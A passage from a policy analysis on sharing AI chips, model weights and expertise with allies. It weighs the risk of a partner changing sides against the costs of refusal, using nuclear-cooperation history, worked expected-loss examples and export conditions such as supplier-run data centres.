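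The United States has strained several of its own alliances. President Trump threatened to annex or buy Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally. In July 2026, flying home from a NATO summit, he threatened to withdraw troops from Europe if there was no deal on the island (Hallas, 2026, *Trump threatens troop withdrawals if deal on Greenland isn't struck*). On 22 September he signed an agreement with Denmark and Greenland. *The Greenland Test* (Tabatabai and Drennan, 2026) says the agreement gave Trump much of what he wanted except sovereignty, and warns that the United States may be increasingly alone in a crisis.

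Two days later, news broke of a dispute with Britain over AI. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, and that an American official said the aim was to secure US systems first. The administration soon dropped the request, according to an 11 October report relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

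A wider technology agreement between the two countries is also in trouble. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, describes talks that have only partly restarted and have not settled disputes over Britain's digital services tax or online safety rules. The agreement rests on an informal memorandum, so either side can let it lapse with few legal consequences.

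This does not mean that Britain or Denmark is about to side with China or Russia. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why NATO and the Transatlantic Bond Will Outlast Trump*, Charles Kupchan, a former White House adviser on Europe, argues that the alliance is much more likely to survive than to collapse, because the United States needs its European bases and Europe would need a decade or more to replace American forces. This is a good argument against a lasting rupture, but it is less reassuring about temporary ones. American decisions interrupted British access to new American models twice in 2026, in June and September.

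An assessor should therefore estimate the chance of an interruption separately from the chance of a change of sides. For America's closest allies, interruptions now look fairly likely and a change of sides very unlikely. But interruptions still do harm. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that when a state withdraws from a treaty, it damages its relations with the other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it. Similarly, a supplier that often cuts off its friends may find them less willing to accept its conditions next time.

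### Warning signs

After a partner changes sides, people find many earlier events that look like warnings. To judge whether a sign is useful, an assessor also has to know how often it appears in partnerships that survive.

Suppose the chance of a break in the coming year is 3 per cent, and that a certain sign appears before 60 per cent of breaks. If it also appears in 40 per cent of the years without a break nearby, seeing it raises the chance only to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.388), or about 4 per cent. If it appears in just 5 per cent of those years, seeing it raises the chance to 27 per cent. (These percentages are invented, because nobody has counted most of the signs below.)

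**Uncoordinated military action** is a weak sign that a partner will change sides. China shelled Jinmen in 1958 without consulting Moscow, but that looks like a warning mostly in hindsight. Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 without telling Washington, and less than two years later the United States agreed to share nuclear weapon designs with Britain. Such action deserves more weight if it could drag the supplier into a war, as Khrushchev feared the shelling might.

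**Refusal to share in return** is also an unreliable warning sign. British scientists helped the United States build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress barred American officials from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. The two countries still helped to found NATO three years later. China's reluctance to hand over the Sidewinder missile gave Moscow some evidence of Chinese priorities, but friendly countries often behave similarly.

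**Demands for full independence** are just as ambiguous. France built its own nuclear arsenal, left NATO's military command in 1966 and told foreign troops to leave its territory, but it never sided with the Soviet Union, and it rejoined the command in 2009. Such demands do show that the partner is trying to reduce the supplier's leverage, and if it succeeds, it would lose less by breaking away.

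**Growing ties with the rival** have the best support of the four signs, because new outside alliances had the largest effect on early endings in Leeds and Savun's study. Leeds and Savun think their estimate of that effect, 226 per cent, is probably misleading, since a state that already wants to leave an alliance will look for a new partner first. This matters less to a forecaster than to a historian, because a sign can be useful even if it is a symptom of the decision to leave. However, the study counted formal alliances of any kind, not trade or investment with a rival. Almost every American partner trades heavily with China, so trade alone does little to show which partners might change sides. Joint military exercises and intelligence sharing with China, and Chinese staff inside sensitive sites, are more informative.

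The changes with the best statistical support are less dramatic: a new political system, a non-democratic ruler with a new base of support, or a marked shift in power. An assessor can check for these using public information, without judging anyone's intentions. But they are too common to serve as alarms, since power probably shifts by 10 per cent at some point in most long alliances, so they are better reasons to review a transfer than to cancel it.

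Several warning signs at once are worse than one, but by less than it seems, because they may share a cause. In 1958 the shelling, the missile and the quarrel over a joint submarine fleet all reflected the same dispute about who should direct Chinese policy, so treating them as three independent pieces of evidence would have exaggerated the danger.

### From a yearly chance to a longer one

Let *h* be the chance of a break in any one year. The partnership survives a year with probability 1 − *h* and survives *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance of a break within *T* years is therefore:

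1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

| Yearly chance | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% |
| 8% | 34% | 81% |

An annual risk that seems small can therefore approach 50% over the life of a power station. Transferred AI technology loses value much faster than a power station does, so it matters when a partner might change sides, as well as how likely that is.

### A worked example

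Every input in this example is illustrative. A partner has a 3 per cent chance of a break each year, close to the historical rate of violation. The supplier is considering sharing a chip cluster, a set of model weights and a training programme for engineers. Losses are in points, where 100 points is the harm the supplier would suffer if the partner turned against it on the day the chips arrived.

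- The chip cluster starts at 100 points and loses half its value every two years, the rate used earlier for ageing chips.
- The weights also start at 100 points but lose half their value every six months, because open models catch up.
- The training starts at only 30 points, since engineers can do little without chips, and it loses 10 per cent a year.

For each year, the assessor multiplies the chance that the break comes in that year by the value left, then adds up the years:

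expected loss = Σ *h*(1 − *h*)^(*t*−1) × *V*(*t*)

Here *V*(*t*) is the value left in year *t*. If a break always comes halfway through the year, the first ten years look like this:

| Year | Chance of a break in that year | Chips | Weights | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 84 | 50 | 28 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 59 | 12.5 | 26 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 42 | 3 | 23 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 21 | 0.2 | 19 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 4 | 0 | 11 |
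| **Expected loss over all ten years** | | **7.8** | **2.0** | **5.0** |

For the chips, the expected loss is 0.030 × 84, or 2.5 points, in the first year, 1.7 in the second and 1.2 in the third. Three-quarters of the expected loss from the weights falls in the first year. The training programme was initially worth less than a third as much as the weights, but its expected loss is two and a half times as large because the engineers will still know most of what they learned if the break comes late.

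The results depend heavily on some assumptions and hardly at all on others:

| Assumption changed | Chips | Weights | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Yearly chance of 1% | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Yearly chance of 8% | 19.0 | 5.2 | 11.2 |
| Chips halve in value every four years | 13.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Weights halve in value every two years | 7.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Engineers' skills never fade | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.9 |
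| Supplier keeps chips and weights up to date | 26.3 | 26.3 | 5.0 |
| No break for three years, then 3% a year | 2.6 | under 0.1 | 3.0 |

Raising the yearly chance that the partner changes sides from 1 to 8 per cent makes every loss about seven times larger but does not change how the packages rank. An assessor who only has to choose between packages can therefore spend less effort on that chance, which nobody knows, and more on estimating how fast each package loses its value.

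Continued supply has the largest effect on the expected loss. Ageing protects the supplier only if it makes one delivery and stops. If the supplier replaces the chips as they age and sends each new model, the partner always holds close to the full 100 points. The expected loss then more than triples for the chips and rises thirteenfold for the weights. Most real agreements promise continuing supply.

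The example also values the packages separately, although chips, weights and skills are worth more together. If a proposal includes more than one of them, the assessor should estimate their combined value.

### What the calculation leaves out

The chance of a partner changing sides varies from year to year, although treating it as constant is convenient. An elderly ruler, a disputed election or the end of a war can concentrate the risk in a few years. This timing can change which package is most dangerous. In the last row of the table, where the partner is safe for three years, it is the training programme. An assessor who can tell when the risk is likely to be highest should use a separate *h* for each year.

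Years without a break are also evidence that a partner is steady. Suppose an assessor thinks a partner is equally likely to be steady, with a 1 per cent chance of a break each year, or shaky, with an 8 per cent chance. After 20 years without a break, the probability that the partner is steady rises to 81 per cent, and the estimated chance of a break in the next year falls from 4.5 to 2.3 per cent. This reasoning fails if the causes of a break build up unseen, as they did in the Shah's Iran.

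Transferring the technology can itself change the chance of a break. The finding on non-military cooperation suggests that it might make a break less likely. A 62 per cent reduction would lower a yearly chance of 3 per cent to 1.1 per cent. But the finding on shifts in power suggests that a break could become more likely if AI made the partner much stronger. A 154 per cent increase would raise the 3 per cent to 7.6 per cent. Neither figure is a reliable forecast for AI. The first may reflect existing trust, because states that trust each other may write broader agreements. The second relies on an index of national power that counts things like steel, population and soldiers, but not computing.

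Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the partner still needs the supplier after the transfer. Refusing the transfer can also change the chance that the partner switches sides. The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* mentions the danger that an overprotective supplier will drive Gulf states to its adversaries. The right comparison is therefore between the chance of a switch if the partner receives the technology and the chance if it doesn't.

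The expected loss also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. A 20 per cent chance of losing 10 points and a 0.2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 both have an expected loss of 2. A government could absorb the loss of 10 points many times, but a loss of 1,000 might mean a crippling cyber attack or defeat in a war. The record of a few hundred alliances is too small to distinguish a 0.2 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance, yet the expected loss would be five times larger at 1 per cent. For unreleased models and very large clusters, the supplier should first ask whether it could survive the worst plausible outcome, and use the expected loss only if it could.

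## What refusing to share costs

Refusing a transfer avoids the losses estimated above only if the partner goes without the technology. If the partner builds its own or buys from someone else, the supplier has given up income and leverage and may still face the same capability later. The United States refused to share nuclear technology with its closest ally in 1946, and historians have documented the results well.

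### Britain, cut off and readmitted

Britain had its own atomic bomb project during the Second World War. In August 1943 Churchill and President Franklin Roosevelt agreed at Quebec to merge it with the American one, and a year later they agreed to keep cooperating after the war. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the second agreement did not bind his successor. When a British officer raised it that June, the Americans could not find their copy.

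The McMahon Act of 1946 ended the partnership by making it a crime to pass nuclear secrets to any other country. Congress was still debating it when news broke that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had spied for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, had done far more damage by describing the plutonium bomb to Soviet agents in 1945. Wartime sharing with a loyal ally had therefore helped an enemy, but the Act came too late to prevent it.

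The British government restarted its own project because it feared that the United States would withdraw from Europe and that Britain would lose its standing as a great power. It tested a bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952. The American refusal to share probably delayed Britain by a few years. In 1949 American officials offered to set aside American-made bombs for British use if Britain cut back its project. Those bombs would have armed Britain well before 1952, but the British were unwilling "to depend on others for weapons of this supreme importance". They offered to limit their project instead, but Fuchs's arrest in 1950 ended the talks.

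According to the UK Defence Journal, the engineer Leonard Owen, who worked on the project, later called the McMahon Act "probably one of the best things that happened" because it made the British think for themselves. But the Act also made the two countries solve the same problems separately. When their weapon designers met again in August and September 1958, the Americans described nine designs and the British seven, and each side had answers that the other lacked. One British scientist thought the meetings had gained his side two years of knowledge. Adapting an American warhead cut the price of a British hydrogen bomb from £1.2 million to £500,000.

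The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, and Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test, both in late 1957, had made those meetings possible. President Dwight Eisenhower already thought the McMahon Act was a mistake. British officials told the historian Baylis that many American scientists, officials and politicians had agreed with Eisenhower and worked to repeal the act. In 1958 Congress allowed the United States to share weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Only Britain qualified, because it had built what the United States had refused to help it build.

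The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. It covers weapon design information, submarine reactors and nuclear materials, but not complete weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says the agreement has cut Britain's costs significantly while leaving Britain in control of its own weapons. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) reports that the latest amendment removed the end date for transfers of nuclear material and equipment.

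Britain stayed on the American side throughout the twelve-year refusal because it feared the Soviet Union and no other country could protect it. Since 1958 it has also relied on American missiles and warhead components, so it would lose more by leaving. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) argues that politics now sustains the arrangement more than technical need does. The United States limited its help to basic technology between 1963 and 1971, and British officials still worried in the 1980s that the help might stop altogether.

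### France and Egypt

The United States also refused to share with France, which tested its own bomb in 1960. In the mid-1960s Washington held up the sale of powerful American computers that French weapons scientists wanted. The delay helped persuade the French government to launch the Plan Calcul in 1966, a programme to create a national computer industry. The programme never produced a serious rival to IBM, but France still exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1968. By the early 1970s American scientists were quietly giving the French the "negative guidance" described earlier.

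Refusing to share also left Washington with less influence over what France sold. The CIA noted in 1974 that much of Britain's sensitive nuclear and missile technology came from the United States, so Britain could not legitimately pass it on without American permission. France needed no such permission for technology it had developed itself, and it supplied five of the 12 recipients on Kroenig's list of sensitive nuclear assistance. France had its own reasons for helping Israel and might have done so even with American aid, but the United States could then have threatened to withhold that aid.

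Refusing to share can push a country toward a rival, even though Britain and France both stayed in the Western alliance. In 1955 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could not get American weapons on terms he would accept, so he bought Soviet ones through Czechoslovakia. The next year the United States withdrew an offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union later financed it. Egypt did not depend on American protection, and the Soviet Union was eager to replace the United States as its supplier.

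### Two questions that decide the matter

These cases suggest asking whether the partner could build the technology alone and whether someone else would supply it.

| | No other supplier | Another willing supplier |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner could build it alone** | Refusal delays: Britain and France, and China after the Soviet cut-off | Refusal achieves little: an AI model barely better than free Chinese ones |
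| **Partner could not build it alone** | Refusal prevents, while it lasts: Egypt's requests for sensitive nuclear assistance | Refusal moves the purchase: Egypt's weapons in 1955 |

A country that is refused a technology may later find another supplier. In the 1970s Iran could not get enrichment technology from the United States, but by the late 1980s A. Q. Khan's network was willing to sell it.

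In most cases, refusing to share model weights can delay a country only by the months it takes open models to catch up. No Gulf or Southeast Asian state could make advanced chips within the next few years, so whether refusing to supply chips works depends on how many China can supply instead.

### The case for exporting

A country that buys American chips trains its engineers to use Nvidia's software, orders its next chips from Nvidia, and has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Nvidia's income from these sales pays for the next generation of chips. Every order that Nvidia wins also deprives Huawei of money and experience that would help it improve. The nuclear record offers some support for this argument, since American supplies made Britain and Sweden more dependent on the United States.

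The White House adopted this reasoning in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which favours exporting the full range of American AI technology, from chips to models and technical standards, so that other countries do not adopt a rival's. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, summarised it as "Winning the AI race = market share", according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, compares AI with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei won customers because the United States had no attractive package to offer.

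Industry makes a similar case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called export controls a "failure" that had cost American companies billions of dollars (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion in one quarter from restrictions on a single chip designed for China. Huang has an interest in selling more chips, but China has spent more on its own chip industry since the controls began.

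Of the research papers, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* comes closest to the administration's view of the harm restrictions do. It warns of a slow drift away from American control as partners realise that the powers Washington built to restrain China could also be used against them. CSET is more cautious about the benefits of exporting. It thinks the Gulf deals will give the United States a lasting advantage only if Washington adds formal oversight, fits the deals into a consistent framework and coordinates with its allies.

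### Chips do not choose the model

As AI Frontiers points out, the comparison with 5G has a serious flaw, because a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's software, but an Nvidia chip can run anyone's AI model. Of 103 models that Chinese developers released in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. Many Western companies run Chinese open models on American chips because they can keep their data private and adapt the models. Selling more American chips abroad could therefore increase the use of Chinese models.

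Dean Ball, the main White House author of the 2025 order promoting AI exports, has acknowledged that the United States could end up subsidising foreign data centres that run Chinese models. He suggests that American developers help build the data centres and run their own services there, as OpenAI has begun to do. AI Frontiers also favours renting out chips that stay in American or closely allied data centres, where the supplier can vet customers. But many governments want their own data centres so that nobody can cut them off.

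This reply refutes the claim that chip sales spread American models. It is a weaker objection to the claim about leverage, because a government that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips will still want new Nvidia chips in a few years.

### What Huawei can deliver in 2026

David Sacks, President Trump's chief AI adviser at the time, argued in 2025 that China was already exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to poorer countries. In December of that year, AI Frontiers replied that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips and probably would not until it could meet demand in China. AI Frontiers cited an estimate that Huawei would make 805,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, far fewer than Chinese buyers wanted.

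Huawei has since begun to look for foreign buyers. In August 2026 it bid to supply the Egyptian government with 2,008 Ascend chips within 12 months, according to Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026). The Next Web's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* reports that the State Department then approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about a rival bid. Huawei was also reportedly preparing to launch its AI chips in South Korea in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*). Its regional cloud chief said in June that it was considering Latin America.

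These plans are small beside Nvidia's business. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire estimates that Huawei will produce about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions. He estimates that Nvidia's best chip is about five times as good as Huawei's and, based on Huawei's published plans, expects it to be 17 times as good in two years. McGuire worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, so he has a stake in their success, but reports on Huawei's bids also describe its chips as well behind. Huawei is trying to compensate by linking many chips together and making its own memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Its next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027.

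China's shortage does not rule out exports that Beijing wants for political reasons. The Egyptian order would take about 0.25 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2025.

### How partners have responded

The AI Diffusion Rule offended some allies by leaving them out of its top tier. Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy, and CSIS expected them to resent their exclusion bitterly. The European Commission objected publicly on the day the rule appeared. CSIS also predicted that middle-tier countries might band together to build technology good enough to free them from Washington, probably using open models. Washington never enforced the rule, so nobody knows whether they would have. The UAE instead negotiated better terms.

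Many governments are paying for national AI projects. The UAE has published its own Falcon models since 2023, India subsidises chips and the training of Indian models, and the EU announced €20 billion for large AI data centres in 2025. The Emirati and Indian efforts began before the tiers existed, so resentment of the tiers was not their original motive. Most of this work relies on Nvidia chips, so these countries are becoming less dependent on American models but not on American hardware.

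Malaysia may go further. In May 2025 an official announced a national project using Huawei's chips. Her office retracted the remarks a day later without explanation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). The US Commerce Department had just warned that using the chips could violate American export rules. By September 2026 Malaysia was again leaning towards Huawei, for a $494 million project to keep control of its national data. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, reports that Malaysia had signed nothing, but that no foreign government had previously chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones so openly.

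After the new licence rule took effect in November, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four of the five countries the rule covers, including Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Malaysia was already leaning towards Huawei two months earlier, when most Malaysian buyers could get Nvidia's chips without an American licence. The halt gives it another reason to choose Huawei. If it does, supporters of exports will probably blame the new rule, but the rule would be only part of the explanation.

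### When refusal only moves the purchase

The size of the order largely determines whether Huawei could replace an American supplier. By McGuire's ratio, Egypt's 2,008 chips would match about 400 of Nvidia's best. Huawei can supply that many, so an American refusal would probably just give Huawei the contract. To match the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 in 2025, Huawei would need to deliver about 175,000, more than a fifth of its estimated output that year. Matching the 500,000 chips a year once discussed for the UAE would take 2.5 million a year, about three times that output, so refusing an order that large would delay the buyer by years.

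Refusing to share can be worse than sharing if it pushes the partner towards a rival. In the earlier worked example, sharing a chip cluster had an expected loss of 7.8 points over ten years, with a 3 per cent yearly chance of a break. Suppose refusal raises that chance to 8 per cent. The expected loss would then be 19 points if the partner had the full cluster. If it could buy only a fifth of the computing power elsewhere, the expected loss would be 0.2 × 19, or 3.8 points, about half the loss from sharing. If it could buy half, the expected loss would be 9.5 points, more than the loss from sharing. The two options are equal when the partner can replace about 41 per cent of the computing power it asked for (7.8 / 19).

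For an order the size of G42's, 41 per cent would mean about 72,000 Huawei chips. Beijing could divert that many from Chinese buyers only by considerably harming its own AI companies, but Huawei could fill an entire order the size of Egypt's.

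## Setting conditions and ending a transfer

Sharing technology on conditions may be better than refusing if the partner would otherwise just go to another supplier. Nuclear suppliers have attached conditions to their exports since the 1950s. They have asked for much more since India's 1974 nuclear test, which showed that a promise of "peaceful" use gives little protection when "peaceful" is left undefined.

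### What nuclear suppliers ask for

The United States tightened its law in 1978, four years after India's test. It exports reactors and fuel only under a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine criteria that an agreement must meet if the partner has no nuclear weapons, unless the president grants an exemption. The partner must promise not to use anything it receives for any military purpose or for a nuclear explosive, a promise that a "peaceful" explosion like India's would clearly break.

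The partner must also accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material, whoever supplied it. Ordinary inspections cover only what a government declares, and in the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq and North Korea had hidden weapons work from them. The IAEA then wrote the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites, including undeclared ones. By September 2026, 146 of these protocols were in force. Inspectors can report suspected violations, but they cannot stop a government from expelling them, as North Korea did in 2002.

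Under supplier consent, a partner needs American approval before it enriches or reprocesses American fuel, or any fuel that has been through an American reactor. This gives the United States a veto, but it can also give approval in advance. In 1988 it gave Japan 30 years' consent to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing, which pleased an ally but gave up much of the veto's leverage.

Russia set a different condition at Bushehr, the Iranian power station that West German firms had left half-built. Under a 2005 agreement, Russia supplies the fuel and Iran must return it after use, so that Iran can't extract the plutonium. Spent fuel has to cool for years before it can be shipped, so some plutonium is always on the site. Even so, Bushehr has worried Western governments much less than Iran's enrichment plants have.

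If a partner tests a bomb or ends inspections, the United States may demand the return of everything it supplied and any plutonium made with it. This right matters most when the partner has become hostile, but a hostile government is unlikely to hand the material over. American law also requires the United States to stop nuclear exports after such a breach, but the president can waive this requirement.

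### The Emirati pledge and the Saudi agreement

In its 2009 agreement, the UAE went beyond the nine criteria by promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess nuclear fuel on its territory, and to bring the Additional Protocol into force before it received any American exports. American officials called these terms the "gold standard". Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 American agreements in force, of which only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet that standard. The UAE can seek new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a more generous deal.

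The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear agreement in July 2026, and President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, predicts that it will come into force later that month, although the new Democratic majorities in Congress could obstruct it in 2027. Trump insists that Saudi Arabia must first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition.

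According to the Arms Control Association, which opposes the agreement, the two countries will spend two years studying whether Saudi Arabia should enrich uranium. If both then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich to 5 per cent, and to 20 per cent after a further study. The United States might build and run the plant as a "black box", like Urenco's, but the association warns that Saudi Arabia could seize it if relations broke down. According to press reports, if the study concludes against the plant, Saudi Arabia could build its own after ten years or find another supplier.

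The US-Saudi agreement does not require the Additional Protocol, which is meant to help IAEA inspectors find secret sites. Inspectors would get extra access only at sites where the two countries work together. This is a more serious weakness than the enrichment clause, because the gap in inspections would exist from the first day, while Washington can still refuse to approve enrichment and the US energy secretary sees no near-term reason for it. Secret sites are a concern because the Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that his country would quickly follow if Iran built a bomb.

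### How Washington stopped South Korea

The United States has twice used a partner's dependence on it to stop a nuclear weapons programme. South Korea's programme began after the United States decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the country. President Park Chung-hee doubted that the rest would stay, and he started a secret weapons project. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) traces the American response through declassified cables.

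In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that South Korean defence planners wanted the bomb. By autumn American officials knew that Seoul was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. An intelligence study in January 1975 estimated that South Korea would need up to ten years to build a weapon, so Washington had time to act before the plant was built.

American officials began by "nailing down the rights in our agreements". They got Seoul to accept an American veto on reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors. They also spoke to the other suppliers. A French official said there was little money in reprocessing and that France would accept a cancellation if its company was compensated. Canada, embarrassed by India's test, pressed South Korea to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a condition of buying a Canadian reactor.

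The American ambassador did not ask Seoul to cancel the French plant until the late summer of 1975. Korean ministers refused in September and October. They said the plant was for research, and asked why Japan could have a much larger one. When an American official told the Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs, the ambassador conceded that this point was "devastating".

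The United States could also withhold credits. A State Department memorandum published by the National Security Archive proposed warning Seoul that it would lose $249 million in credits for its second American power reactor. A cable from January 1976 shows a Korean official looking for a way to agree. He told the Americans that his minister now accepted that reprocessing was too expensive, but that Seoul still needed assurances about what the United States would do in return. South Korea gave up its planned reprocessing plant in early 1976.

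American pressure stopped South Korea's reprocessing plant, but the interest and some of the skill survived. The Wilson Center dates the formal suspension of the weapons programme to December 1976, more than a year and a half after South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Time's *Radioactive Slips*, the head of the reprocessing project kept its blueprints on a shelf in his study. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

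### Taiwan, and why pressure worked

Taiwan began its programme after China's 1964 test. Canada sold it a research reactor that was much like CIRUS and started up in 1973. Under American pressure, Taiwan promised in 1976 not to reprocess spent fuel, but it later resumed work in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. Washington then demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor, which it did within months.

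Both governments faced a stronger enemy next door and relied on the United States for protection and electricity. Taiwan's six power reactors were American designs and supplied about half of its power in the mid-1980s. Losing American support would have harmed either government more than a bomb would have helped it. In both cases, American officials learned of the weapons work before the partner had enough plutonium for a bomb.

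Moscow knew early that China wanted nuclear weapons, but it was itself supplying the Chinese programme. By the time it stopped helping, China had its own uranium and a nearly complete enrichment plant, and Mao was willing to do without Soviet protection. India had no alliance with Canada to lose, and the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, notes that the uranium used to make the plutonium for India's bomb was not Canadian. Indira Gandhi dismissed the Canadian prime minister's warning as "hypothetical".

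A supplier's leverage can fail because the partner finds another source, or because the supplier comes to need the partner more. Both happened with Pakistan. It had a contract with France for a reprocessing plant, and France withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. But Pakistan already had A. Q. Khan's centrifuge designs, which gave it another route to a bomb. The United States cut off aid in 1979, then restored it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

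Like South Korea, the Gulf states face a hostile neighbor, Iran, and rely on American protection, but unlike South Korea they have plenty of money and could also turn to China as a supplier. Threatening to withdraw protection is also risky, because doubt about American protection led Park to seek a bomb.

### The same conditions for AI

The table rates seven conditions separately for leaks to a third party and for a break.

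| Condition | Against leaks | After a break | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier-run data centres | Strong | Moderate | Planned for two-thirds of Qatar's chips and most of the Abu Dhabi campus |
| Customer checks | Moderate | None | Required by the November rule, to find large Chinese customers |
| Limits on cluster size | Weak | Strong | No general limit since the Diffusion Rule's repeal |
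| Staged deliveries | Weak | Strong | Possible for Saudi Arabia, which still needs licences; largely given up for G42 |
| Chip location checks | Strong against smuggling, none against renting | None | Optional |
| Inspection rights | Moderate | Weak | In the Qatar agreement; reduced in the UAE |
| Remote disabling | Moderate | Strong if it works | Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch |

**Supplier-run data centres** are the AI version of the black-box plant. The supplier controls who uses the chips, and its engineers keep most of the operating skill. If relations broke down, the host could still seize the building. The November rule encourages this arrangement because, as Morrison Foerster note, its licence requirement for five countries exempts operators headquartered in the United States.

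**Customer checks** depend on what a company finds out about its customers, and no equivalent of an IAEA inspector verifies its findings. If the recipient government became hostile, checking the company's customers would not help.

**Limits on cluster size and staged deliveries** work best against a break, because they limit what the partner holds at that point. In the earlier worked example, halving the chips would halve the expected loss. The supplier can enforce these limits without the partner's cooperation by refusing the next shipment. The BIS policy on sales to China shows that American law can already impose a volume limit. G42 has no comparable limit today, but its exemption ends in April 2027, which gives Washington one clear chance to ask for new terms.

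**Chip location checks** can work by having a trusted server send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for locating its chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the Senate earlier that year, proposed making location checks compulsory. These checks would detect smuggling, but they would not help if an ally broke with the supplier, because the chips would still be where the supplier expected them.

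**Inspection rights** help while relations are good. Inspectors can count chips, read customer records and find unauthorised equipment. But they need visas, which the host can refuse as soon as relations break down. The supplier would at least know from the inspectors' departure that something was wrong.

**Remote disabling** would deal with a break most directly. A less drastic version is a chip that needs a new code from the supplier every few months and slows down without one. With either version, an enemy who stole the codes could shut down every customer at once. A state that holds the chips might also find a way around the lock, as it might with locked model weights. No American rule in force appears to require such a mechanism, and chip companies fear that including one would make customers stop trusting their products.

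None of these conditions works as well as control over reactor fuel. A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, so a supplier can stop it by ending deliveries. Chips keep running without further deliveries. The closest equivalent in AI is letting a partner use a model over a network, because the partner needs the supplier's permission every day.

### Will partners accept dependence?

Many allies will not accept such conditions. Saudi Arabia resisted the gold standard through a decade of talks, and Pakistan feared that American nuclear locks contained a hidden switch. Since Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026, allies have known that a switch may be used against them for reasons unrelated to their own conduct.

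This objection is strong against remote disabling but weaker against the other conditions. Many states accept dependence if the price is good and the terms are predictable. Sweden, for example, chose American enriched uranium because it was cheap. A supplier can make its conditions easier to accept by writing down in advance what would cause a cut-off, giving notice, and promising to maintain existing equipment through minor disputes. Each promise gives up some leverage, but the supplier would have little leverage anyway if the partner bought from Huawei to avoid depending on it.

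Unequal treatment of partners does more damage. South Korean officials complained repeatedly about Japan's reprocessing plant, and the UAE insisted on the right to match its neighbours' nuclear terms. The UAE's chip exemptions may prompt similar requests. Before granting an exception, a supplier should therefore weigh the consequences as if several other partners would get it too.

### Slowing down and stopping

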